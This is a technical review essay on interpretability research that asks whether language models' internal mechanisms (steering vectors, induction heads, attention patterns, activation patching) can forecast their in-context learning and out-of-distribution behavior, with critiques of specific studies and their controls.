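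Another experiment weakens the idea that examples and steering act on a single internal belief by moving the model in the same internal direction. Bigelow and colleagues extracted steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. Adding just one example to a single-question prompt abruptly changed the vector's direction. When scaled to equal length, vectors from longer prompts also had a weaker effect on behavior, which they call counter-intuitive and leave unexplained. Two influences can add up in log odds without sharing a direction, so these results don't contradict the formula.

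### The case for linking levels of explanation

Bigelow and colleagues do not claim to have found a circuit. They appeal to the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that an information-processing system can be explained at several levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Cognitive scientists have often used Bayesian models to explain human learning at the first level without knowing what the neurons do. On this view, a formula that covers both a prompt and an intervention on activations connects behavior to representations, and future work can look for the underlying mechanism.

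This is a reasonable research strategy, and the steering half of the formula supports it. Someone who had seen only the model's outputs would have had no particular reason to expect that adding a vector at layer 12 would count as a fixed amount of evidence. In the half about examples, however, no attention head or other component corresponds to $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, and the heads whose contributions Gao and Gao measured have not been connected to it. Bigelow and colleagues themselves ask in which layers the model weighs the evidence, and how.

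Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, supply part of what is missing. They trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from a fixed set of biased dice, without telling the model which die had produced each sequence. In the trained model, the state after $t$ rolls is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

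where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is a task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues found that they approximate the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each die given the rolls so far.

They then applied the same analysis to the persona setting of Bigelow and colleagues and reported that, in an instruction-tuned language model, the weights rise with the number of examples much as a Bayesian probability would. This is closer to a mechanistic forecast, because a researcher could read the weights from the hidden states before seeing the model's answer. The approach applies to tasks the model already has vectors for. When the small transformers were given a die outside the training set, they relied on a different part of the internal state, nearly perpendicular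 to the task vectors. The approach also failed on sequences with hidden bracket strings, where no short summary of the past is enough to predict the next symbol.

### Whether the model holds a belief

"Belief" in the formula means the probability that the model gives the persona's answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides evidence that a model can give such answers without internally treating them as true.

 

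*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that, across 15 historical personas, Llama 3.3 70B took on the persona's identity 100% of the time when a system prompt asked for it and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. Its internal representations of which statements are true did not shift to match. A forecast of when a model starts answering as a persona may therefore not predict what the model represents as true.

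Researchers also dispute whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. If such a learner gives "yes" a 30% probability as the next answer, its probability of "yes" for the answer after that, averaged over what the next answer might be, must also be 30%. Otherwise it could predict how its probability would change and should already have changed it. Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They consider the Bayesian hypothesis falsified.

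That result is compatible with the good fit of the persona formula. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than raw data from individual ones, and compare this to findings that groups of people can behave optimally in aggregate when individuals do not. If the curve is right, whether the model is Bayesian hardly matters for forecasting, but the claim to have found a "common Bayesian mechanism" needs more evidence than a good fit.

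### Belief while reading a story

The formula works partly because the examples, unlike ordinary text, all provide the same kind of evidence and point the same way. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati et al., 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short synthetic stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was from 0 to 10. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. The happiness rating dropped at the fall, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both reversed at the rescue.

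The researchers trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the model's internal state after it had read the story but before it was asked about any emotion. They did not try to predict these curves from the number of sentences because, they write, how evidence accumulates is harder to model directly in free text, where it varies enormously with the text. On new stories, the probes' typical error was 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale for emotions and for genres, and 0.11 for an arbitrary set of concepts.

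The probes forecast behavior from the model's internal state, which the persona formula does not do. But a probe reads the state after a given sentence and predicts only the rating the model would give at that point, not how happy the story will seem three sentences later. The probes also learned from the model's own ratings of 2,500 other stories, so their accuracy is evidence that the state contains this information, but not that anyone understands how the model computes it.

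*Stories in Space* also complicates the two-way division between a persona and everything else. Steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. To study this spillover, the researchers mapped the concepts according to how the model rated stories. The distance between two concepts correlated with the spillover between them at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation in spillover among emotions and 18% among genres. The map did not predict spillover among the arbitrary concepts.

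Steering along the probes' directions at a single layer had no effect because later layers undid the change, but steering across a span of seven layers worked. Vectors made by subtracting averages, as in the persona experiments, worked at a single layer. The constant $a$ in the persona formula therefore depends on the steering method as well as on the model and the persona.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a larger study, found a similar division between what internals can and cannot forecast. It measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected all the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often lopsided. For example, steering toward one behavior could strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakened the first. Tracing how a steering vector propagates through the model, using a map learned from ordinary unsteered text, could predict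 whether a side effect would be an increase or a decrease. The size of the side effect depended mainly on which behavior was measured.

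## Two explanations of how models trace a graph in context

The persona formula fitted its data closely but did not identify any component that produces the behavior. For the simpler task of tracing a graph in context, researchers have proposed two mechanisms that are both compatible with the same accuracy curve.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave a language model the list of words visited by a random walk over the grid, but not the grid itself. The model's score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbors on the grid. Guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%, while Llama-3.1-8B scores about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

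### The grid inside the model

For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal states at the word's recent positions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the 16 averages formed a recognizable grid once the prompt was long enough. Rings and honeycomb patterns also appeared when the hidden graph had those shapes. To measure the match, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

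$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. Energy is low when neighboring words have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues therefore concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations into the shape of the graph, and that this reorganization lets it name valid neighbors.

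They considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies whatever followed the current word earlier, and rejected it because the accuracy curve did not match. But their baseline was a perfect copier, which is always right once the current word has appeared before. With $n$ words, its expected accuracy after $l$ steps is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 16 words, a perfect copier would reach 96% after 50 steps, far ahead of Llama. But a real attention head spreads its attention over many positions, and a few repetitions may not be enough to overcome what the model normally predicts after "apple". Llama's slow curve therefore rules out a perfect copier, but not an ordinary induction circuit.

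Park and colleagues also changed the model's state at the last word so that the state's top two components matched those of another word. The model's most likely next word was then a neighbor of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three components raised this to 68%. They call the experiment preliminary and the causal link incomplete. The experiment shows that these directions affect the output, but later layers may process a state moved toward "sand" as if the word were "sand", and a copying mechanism would then predict sand's neighbors too.

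### Copying and its by-product

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives the rival explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so an induction circuit predicts valid next words without a map of the graph. If the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" and later from "apple" to "house", the circuit can split its prediction between "bird" and "house" the next time "apple" appears.

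Arditi explains the grid shape by the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many visits, a word's state therefore becomes roughly its own vector plus the mean of its neighbors' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors. Their top two components had been a shapeless cloud, and afterwards they showed a clear grid. The simplification leaves gaps, which Arditi acknowledges. Real heads transform what they copy, and previous-token heads are active from the start of a prompt, whereas the grid becomes clearly visible only after many words.

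### Disabling the heads and removing the grid

Both accounts imply that accuracy rises as the walk gets longer, so the accuracy curve cannot distinguish them. They differ more clearly in what they predict for interventions on the model. Park and colleagues did not say which heads build or read the grid, so the predictions for their account in this table are inferred from their general claim.

| Intervention in Llama-3.1-8B | Prediction if the model relies on the grid shape | Prediction if the model copies and the shape is a by-product | Result |
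|---|---|---|---|
| Disable induction heads | Small drop, as long as the shape survives | Large drop | From 90% to about 60% (4 heads) or 40% (32 heads); shape survives |
| Disable previous-token heads | Large drop, if these heads build the shape | Large drop | Below 60% (2 heads) or about 30% (32 heads); shape breaks up |
| Remove the grid-shaped representation | Large drop | No drop | From 89.4% to 69.5% |

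Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so the choice of heads did not depend on the grid task. Arditi also found that zeroing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%.

The strongest evidence against Park and colleagues' account is that ablating induction heads cut accuracy by more than half while the grid remained visible, so the grid's shape alone is not enough to maintain accuracy. But the abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* goes too far in claiming that induction circuits fully explain performance. With 32 induction heads disabled, the model still scored about twice the chance level and kept improving with more context. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 or another mechanism may account for this. Arditi also did not use Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion control, so some of the disabled heads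 may have other functions.

The last row comes from Ransome (2026). In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the grid-shaped representation by combining the top two components from ten walks over the same grid into a three-dimensional subspace and deleting it from the model's states. On ten 1,500-word prompts, accuracy fell by 20 points. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect, but this is a weak control because three random directions out of 4,096 hold almost none of the information in a state. A better control would delete three other directions along which the words vary as much as they do in the grid subspace.

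Ransome also combined the interventions. Disabling 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%. Ransome compares this with a chance level of 18.8%, the average share of the 16 words that neighbor a given word. But a random walk visits the well-connected central words more often, which raises chance to about 19.8%, so the two interventions together reduced accuracy roughly to chance.

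Ransome concludes that the shape is a significant part of how previous-token heads help, not a by-product. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model uses the shape as a map. In Arditi's account, the shape consists of information about preceding words, which induction heads need to find a match. Deleting the shape could therefore hurt even a model that only copies.

Park and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is in their original paper, where they describe the causal relationship between the shape and the predictions as strong but incomplete and leave the exact mechanism to future work.

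### The claim that both mechanisms operate

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the graph. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a 16-word ring and fitted a version of the persona formula to the accuracy curves. The fitted constant $b$, the model's initial bias, was lower for the grid than for the ring. They attribute this to the grid's greater complexity, since its 24 edges take 96 bits to list and the ring's 16 take 64. They argue that induction heads would not produce this difference because they treat all transitions alike.

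With only two graphs, any difference in $b$ can be read as a penalty for any other property that differs between them. A model that copies transitions from the prompt would also need a longer prompt for the grid, because the grid has more transitions. So the formula may fit well even if the model doesn't weigh complexity.

Their patching experiment is more direct. They patched the final state from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other that ended in the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 98.7% of the first prompt's preference for its own graph. The patch also made the model favor neighbors that the second prompt had never shown next to the current word, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as evidence against pure copying. But the state came from a 1,400-word prompt in which the walk had crossed each edge dozens of times. By layer 30, the model could already have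 copied the right neighbors from that prompt, and the patch would have carried them over.

Their measurements of the ring's shape are also weaker than the text suggests. Lower values of their normalized Dirichlet energy mean a closer match, but the energy rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones instead of falling. The change is within the margin of error.

### Questions that copying cannot answer

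A different kind of test changes the task and leaves the model intact. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The models usually named a valid neighbor when the walk was at the start of their own reply and the next word came immediately after it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, even though their internal states matched the graph equally well.

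This fits the induction account. In the delayed version, the current token is a formatting marker rather than the last word of the walk, so an induction head has the wrong token to match. A model with a map of the grid should still be able to use it a few tokens later.

Lepori and colleagues then added worked examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid. The rule pairs off all 16 words and the six examples cover 12 of them, so a model could score 33% by guessing among the remaining words other than the query. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but could not apply it to a grid they had seen only through a walk. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, frontier models of 2025 that reason at length before answering, did better when the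 words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Copying can also fail on sequences that involve no map. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* used prompts made of repeated chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a", in which "c" is followed by "a" in one chunk and by "b" in the other. A head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" cannot determine which token comes next. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters nevertheless learned to predict the sequences accurately, and some induction heads in their later layers learned to attend to the token that came next in the right kind of chunk.

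Only the largest of the three models stayed above chance without its induction heads. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the largest would fall to chance too.

Another ablation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is relevant to how Arditi chose heads. It disabled a head that looked like an ordinary previous-token head. If that head only passed on the previous word, an induction head in the next layer should have stopped finding followers. The induction head still found them, but mostly from the wrong kind of chunk. The disabled head had evidently also been carrying information about the wider context, which its attention pattern did not reveal.

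### How the two accounts fare as predictions

Both accounts began as explanations of known results, not as predictions. Park and colleagues developed the energy account after finding the ring shape, and Arditi set out to explain results that Park and colleagues had already published. Arditi had less room to adjust the explanation, however, because the definition of an induction head dates from 2022 and does not involve grids.

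The induction account implies, without any fitted numbers, that the model will name valid neighbors. Park and colleagues forecast that the prompt length at which accuracy starts to climb quickly grows as a power of the grid's size, but they base this on a curve fitted to several grid sizes. They suggest that the relationship might follow from how random links join into one connected network, though they call the analogy loose.

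Neither account predicts how much accuracy falls when an experimenter disables 4 or 32 heads. The perfect copier does give exact numbers, but they are badly wrong.

Park and colleagues found similar shapes and accuracy curves in four other Llama and Gemma models, but Arditi's and Ransome's ablations all used Llama-3.1-8B. Lepori and colleagues' results extend to other models and new tasks, and favor the copying explanation.

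On the ordinary task, a forecaster who had seen a few accuracy curves would do as well as one who knew the mechanism. On the delayed question, someone who knew only that a model names neighbors reliably would probably expect it to do so a few tokens later, but someone who thought it relied on induction heads would have reason to expect lower accuracy. Nobody appears to have recorded that forecast, since Arditi worked at about the same time as Lepori and colleagues.

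A researcher could still record a prediction for a walk that often goes from "apple" to "bird" but never back. If the model uses a map that only places neighbors close together, it should give "apple" a substantial probability after "bird". If it only copies the words that followed "bird" earlier, it should not.

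## Predicting a model's behavior on unseen inputs from its internals

Experiments on in-context learning are rarely designed to score forecasts. Two studies and a competition do score them, but they concern generalization (how a model handles inputs unlike those its developers trained or tested it on), not in-context learning itself. They are relevant because they measure how much better someone can forecast a model's behavior after looking inside it. Work on induction heads and function vectors mostly doesn't measure this.

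### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Every true string in the training data was properly nested, as in "(())()", and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking that the numbers matched or by checking the nesting.

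The rules give different answers only for strings like the one below, which has three opening and three closing brackets but closes one before opening it. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 such strings to find out which rule it followed.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

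The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random seed and strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90%, though only three of those rejected them all.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues used only the attention from the end of familiar strings, where the model gives its answer. In the example, position 3 is a violation because more brackets have closed than opened by then. A head tracks violations if some threshold separates the attention it gives to violations from the attention it gives to all other positions. If at least one head did this on 80% of the relevant familiar strings, they predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule.

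Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head. The rest apparently check nesting another way, and earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an unfamiliar string whenever it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would get only about 75% of familiar strings right, so the models must have used something better on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Someone choosing only between counting and nesting would have had no reason to predict the shortcut.

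They repeated the test on 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary, but the two differ for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Of the models with an early head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% followed the main-clause rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models followed it. Predicting the main-clause rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for predictions based on the heads.

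### A forecast from the training settings

In a stronger test, Li and colleagues compared forecasts based on the heads with forecasts based only on the models' training settings. They scored both with AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecast based on | New models, settings already seen | New models, depth and weight decay not seen |
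|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar training settings, forecasts based only on those settings were more accurate than forecasts based on a model's attention patterns. The attention-based forecasts did better for unseen settings, but the settings-based forecasts had almost no chance there. The 30 models in each held-out group shared the same depth and weight decay, and the number of heads had no significant effect on which rule a model learned. The test shows that attention patterns can distinguish models that differ mostly in their random seeds, which training settings cannot do.

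The five general statistics include the largest attention weight and the average position attended to. None of them measures nesting, yet they gave slightly better forecasts than the heads that track violations. The models' attention therefore contained useful information, but interpreting it as violation tracking did not improve the forecast.

Li and colleagues did not test a forecast based on the models' output probabilities on familiar strings. It would be even simpler to give a model ten unfamiliar strings and see what it does. Forecasting from internals is most useful when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs to try.

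### Ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings

Li and colleagues also forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed a lot, in both directions. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the effect on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were all small.

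If ablating a component doesn't change a model's behavior on the tested prompts, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant on other prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for the ablated component on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation results may therefore not hold on tasks they did not test.

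The paper's most surprising claim is that an attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule while working against that rule. Some heads always attend more to violations of the nesting rule, and disabling attention in models with these heads made them nest less. Other heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and disabling attention in models with these heads made them nest more. But Li and colleagues found this when they classified heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as the forecast does, disabling attention tended to reduce nesting for both kinds. The heads used in the forecast therefore mostly seem to support the rule.

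The question-forming models are a clearer example of heads that predict a behavior apparently without causing it. Disabling the heads that had predicted use of the main-clause rule changed how often the models followed it by less than one percentage point on average.

### A known mechanism compared with the model's confidence

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unusual prompt is correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks:

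- working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object
- checking whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter when instructed to

They then altered the prompts without changing the task, for example by adding typos or writing the names in Chinese.

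Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for the city task:

1. Find the part of the model's internal state that carries the country. Copying this part from one familiar prompt into another should change the answer to the first prompt's country. In this model it is at the last token of the city's name, around layers 13 and 14.
2. Give the model an unusual prompt, then record its answer and that part of its state.
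3. Copy the recorded state into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how many of these prompts now produce the recorded answer. The larger the share, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

Suppose the worked examples in a prompt are all cities in Suriname, the query is Lyon, and the model answers "Suriname". If copying its state at "Lyon" into the familiar prompts makes it answer "France", the model had retrieved the right country but something else determined its original answer. The method would mark "Suriname" as probably wrong.

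Of the alterations, changing the worked examples is closest to in-context learning. With an ordinary prompt, the model named the right country 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues then gave it two examples from the same country and asked about a city in a different country. The baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of this baseline. AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

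| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Simulation was no better than confidence when the examples barely affected the model, but far better when they misled it. Huang and colleagues report that simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of altered prompt and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. They chose alterations that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so this average is weak evidence about milder ones. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better (0.81 against 0.79). They think this is because the questions cover many subjects, while the known mechanism covers only their multiple-choice format.

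Much of the advantage comes from knowing which token's internal state to read. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. On the Suriname examples, a classifier that read the state at the city's name scored 0.92, while one that read the state at the prompt's last token scored 0.86.

Some states in early layers were causally important, passing the copying test almost perfectly, but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

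The method also needs the unusual prompt and the model's answer to it, so it detects errors after they happen. Someone who had only the ordinary prompts could not use it to predict that examples from Suriname would lower accuracy to 72%.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, planned for the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2026, that asks for forecasts about much stronger models. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is an annual contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants in the planned competition would receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a kind of change to the problem, such as new wording, typos or irrelevant information. They would then predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions.

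Such changes can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the organizers' own tests, rephrasing one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

The organizers keep the test problems private and run all entries on their own servers. They plan to use 30 test problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 forecasts. An entry that got 70% of them right would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and probably more because many forecasts are for the same test problem, so small differences between entries will not mean much.

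The AIMO Interpretability Challenge has no final results yet. According to its website, submissions close on October 25, 2026, and the final leaderboard is planned for December. The organizers have reported two baselines, tested on a small sample with an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and one that used the model's uncertainty during its reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier trained on internal state is behind so far, but the margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so the order could easily change.

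### How the forecasts compare

The three projects do differently on the five questions for a claimed prediction.

| Question | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | AIMO challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the result? | No dated record | Method tuned only on familiar prompts | Yes, the test problems are hidden |
| Derived from a mechanism? | From an attention pattern whose causal role is unclear | Yes, mostly from earlier papers | Up to the entrants |
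| Direction or magnitude? | Which rule a model follows | Which answers are more likely to be right | Whether a model stays right |
| New models or tasks? | New models, same task | New prompts, mostly one model | New problems, models of known types |
| Better than a baseline? | Only when training settings cannot help | Yes, when the prompt misleads the model | Not in the organizers' first tests |

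Much the same team had already reported that attention patterns could predict behavior on unfamiliar brackets, in the workshop abstract *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024). The abstract does not establish whether they chose the patterns before seeing how the models behaved.

Whether internal states predict behavior better than the visible text does depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model's internal states 48 tokens into its reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier based on surface features reached 0.52, and one based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.64. The paper describes a fine-tuned language model as a stronger text-based predictor than the word-based classifier, and concludes that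 internal states do not outperform every text-based predictor when the forecasts span different questions.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared their methods with a reader of this kind. For the city task, a second language model that knows geography well could probably spot many wrong answers without access to the first model's internals. The AIMO challenge could provide a more direct comparison because its rules allow entrants to use activations, token probabilities or behavior alone. Entrants must also submit technical reports, so it should be possible to check whether the best forecasts used the models' internals.

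## Why circuit findings rarely yield numbers for the largest models

The studies described so far examined heads or internal vectors in models with up to 70 billion parameters, most of them with fewer than 15 billion. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the studies tested only the answers. Researchers give several reasons for this gap, and some are much more convincing than others.

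### The compute needed to disable every head

Compute was the reason that Olsson and colleagues gave for running no ablations on their large models. Their estimate of $N^{1.33}$ for a full set, where $N$ is the number of parameters, assumes that the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. From 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the compute therefore grows by a factor of

$$1{,}000^{1.33} \approx 10{,}000$$

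The formula may understate the problem. It implies that their 13-billion-parameter model has about ten times as many heads as their 13-million-parameter model, but the actual ratio is 50 (1,600 heads versus 32), which would make the factor 50,000.

Testing one ablation takes so little compute that repeating the test for every head can still take far less than training the model. Olsson and colleagues tested each ablation on 10,000 texts of about 512 tokens. For a trillion-parameter model with, say, 10,000 heads, disabling each one in turn would mean processing about 51 billion tokens. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.5% as many, and the share of compute is smaller still because training takes roughly three times as much work per token. A company that can afford to train such a model can therefore afford to run these tests once, though a university group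 probably can't.

Testing heads in pairs takes many more interventions than testing them one at a time. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, searched for the smallest set of heads that carries a model's answer by patching heads' outputs from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed to match. In models with 336 to 576 heads, ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, or a little under two per pair. The largest Llama 2 has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs, so the same check would take roughly 24 million interventions for one task.

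Limited compute no longer explains the lack of numbers for the largest models as well as it did in 2022, because many claims don't need an exhaustive check. To show that some set of at most three heads is enough, a researcher has to find only one such set. He and colleagues did this with between 32 and 45,000 interventions, even when there were up to $10^{26}$ possible sets. Approximations that need little compute, such as the gradient estimates Bansal and colleagues used on a 66-billion-parameter model, also help to find the heads worth testing. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, identified function-vector heads with a single run of the model, and the resulting vectors worked about as well as those from the usual head-by-head patching.

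### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

Someone outside the company can send a closed model as many prompts as she can pay for, but she can't disable its heads. He and colleagues work out when this makes a claim about a mechanism impossible to establish. They define the information distance $D^*$ as the average evidence per trial, in nats, that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. To assert a true claim with certainty while keeping the risk of asserting a false one at or below $\alpha$, an experimenter needs on average at least

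$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Take the claim that patching a particular set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, the closest false case is exactly 90%, and the distance is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0167$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this requires at least 179 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the distance shrinks to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. If another mechanism would produce exactly the same data, the distance is zero and no number of trials is enough.

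He and colleagues built two small networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities two steps after an input. In the first, four units all feed into each other, while in the second, information passes along a chain in one direction. On a measure of how far a system's parts act as a whole, taken from a theory of consciousness, the first scores 0.28 bits and the second scores 0. Prompts alone can never tell the networks apart at that delay, but reading one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 on which it is after about 17 trials.

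The result is less discouraging for forecasting than it sounds. If two mechanisms gave the same outputs for every input, a forecaster would not need to know which one a model uses. Access to the model's internals matters when mechanisms give the same outputs on the prompts someone has tried but different outputs on others, as counting brackets and checking their nesting did in the models that Li and colleagues trained.

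Lack of access also doesn't explain why nobody has published such forecasts for open models of similar size. Arora and colleagues fitted learning curves for models with up to 405 billion parameters, but they used only the models' outputs. Companies can also inspect their own closed models, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022. Sharkey and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, so a company could have made accurate forecasts from its models' internals without anyone outside knowing.

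### Several circuits for the same behavior

Suppose the researcher does have access and finds a circuit. Other circuits may explain the behavior just as well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that several algorithms for finding circuits need not end with one from which nothing more can be removed. Its counterexample is a network that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

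$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$$

with one unit for each term. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the first two units cancel.

| Units disabled | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 0 |
| First | 0 | $x$ |
| Second | $2x$ | $x$ |
| Third | 0 | $x$ |
| First and second | $x$ | 0 |

Suppose a model has three units and the third is enough alone. Disabling either of the first two does the same damage, but disabling both does none. An algorithm that tries the units one at a time will keep all three. Adding up the errors from single ablations would predict that disabling the first two together does twice the damage of disabling one. Backup heads cause the opposite error, because they make the sum of single ablations lower than the damage from disabling the heads together.

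He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks that all reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. Larger models also differ in this way. Among three instruction-tuned models of one family, all at least 99.9% accurate at naming capitals, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three. Measuring only the two smaller models would have given no reason to expect three in the largest.

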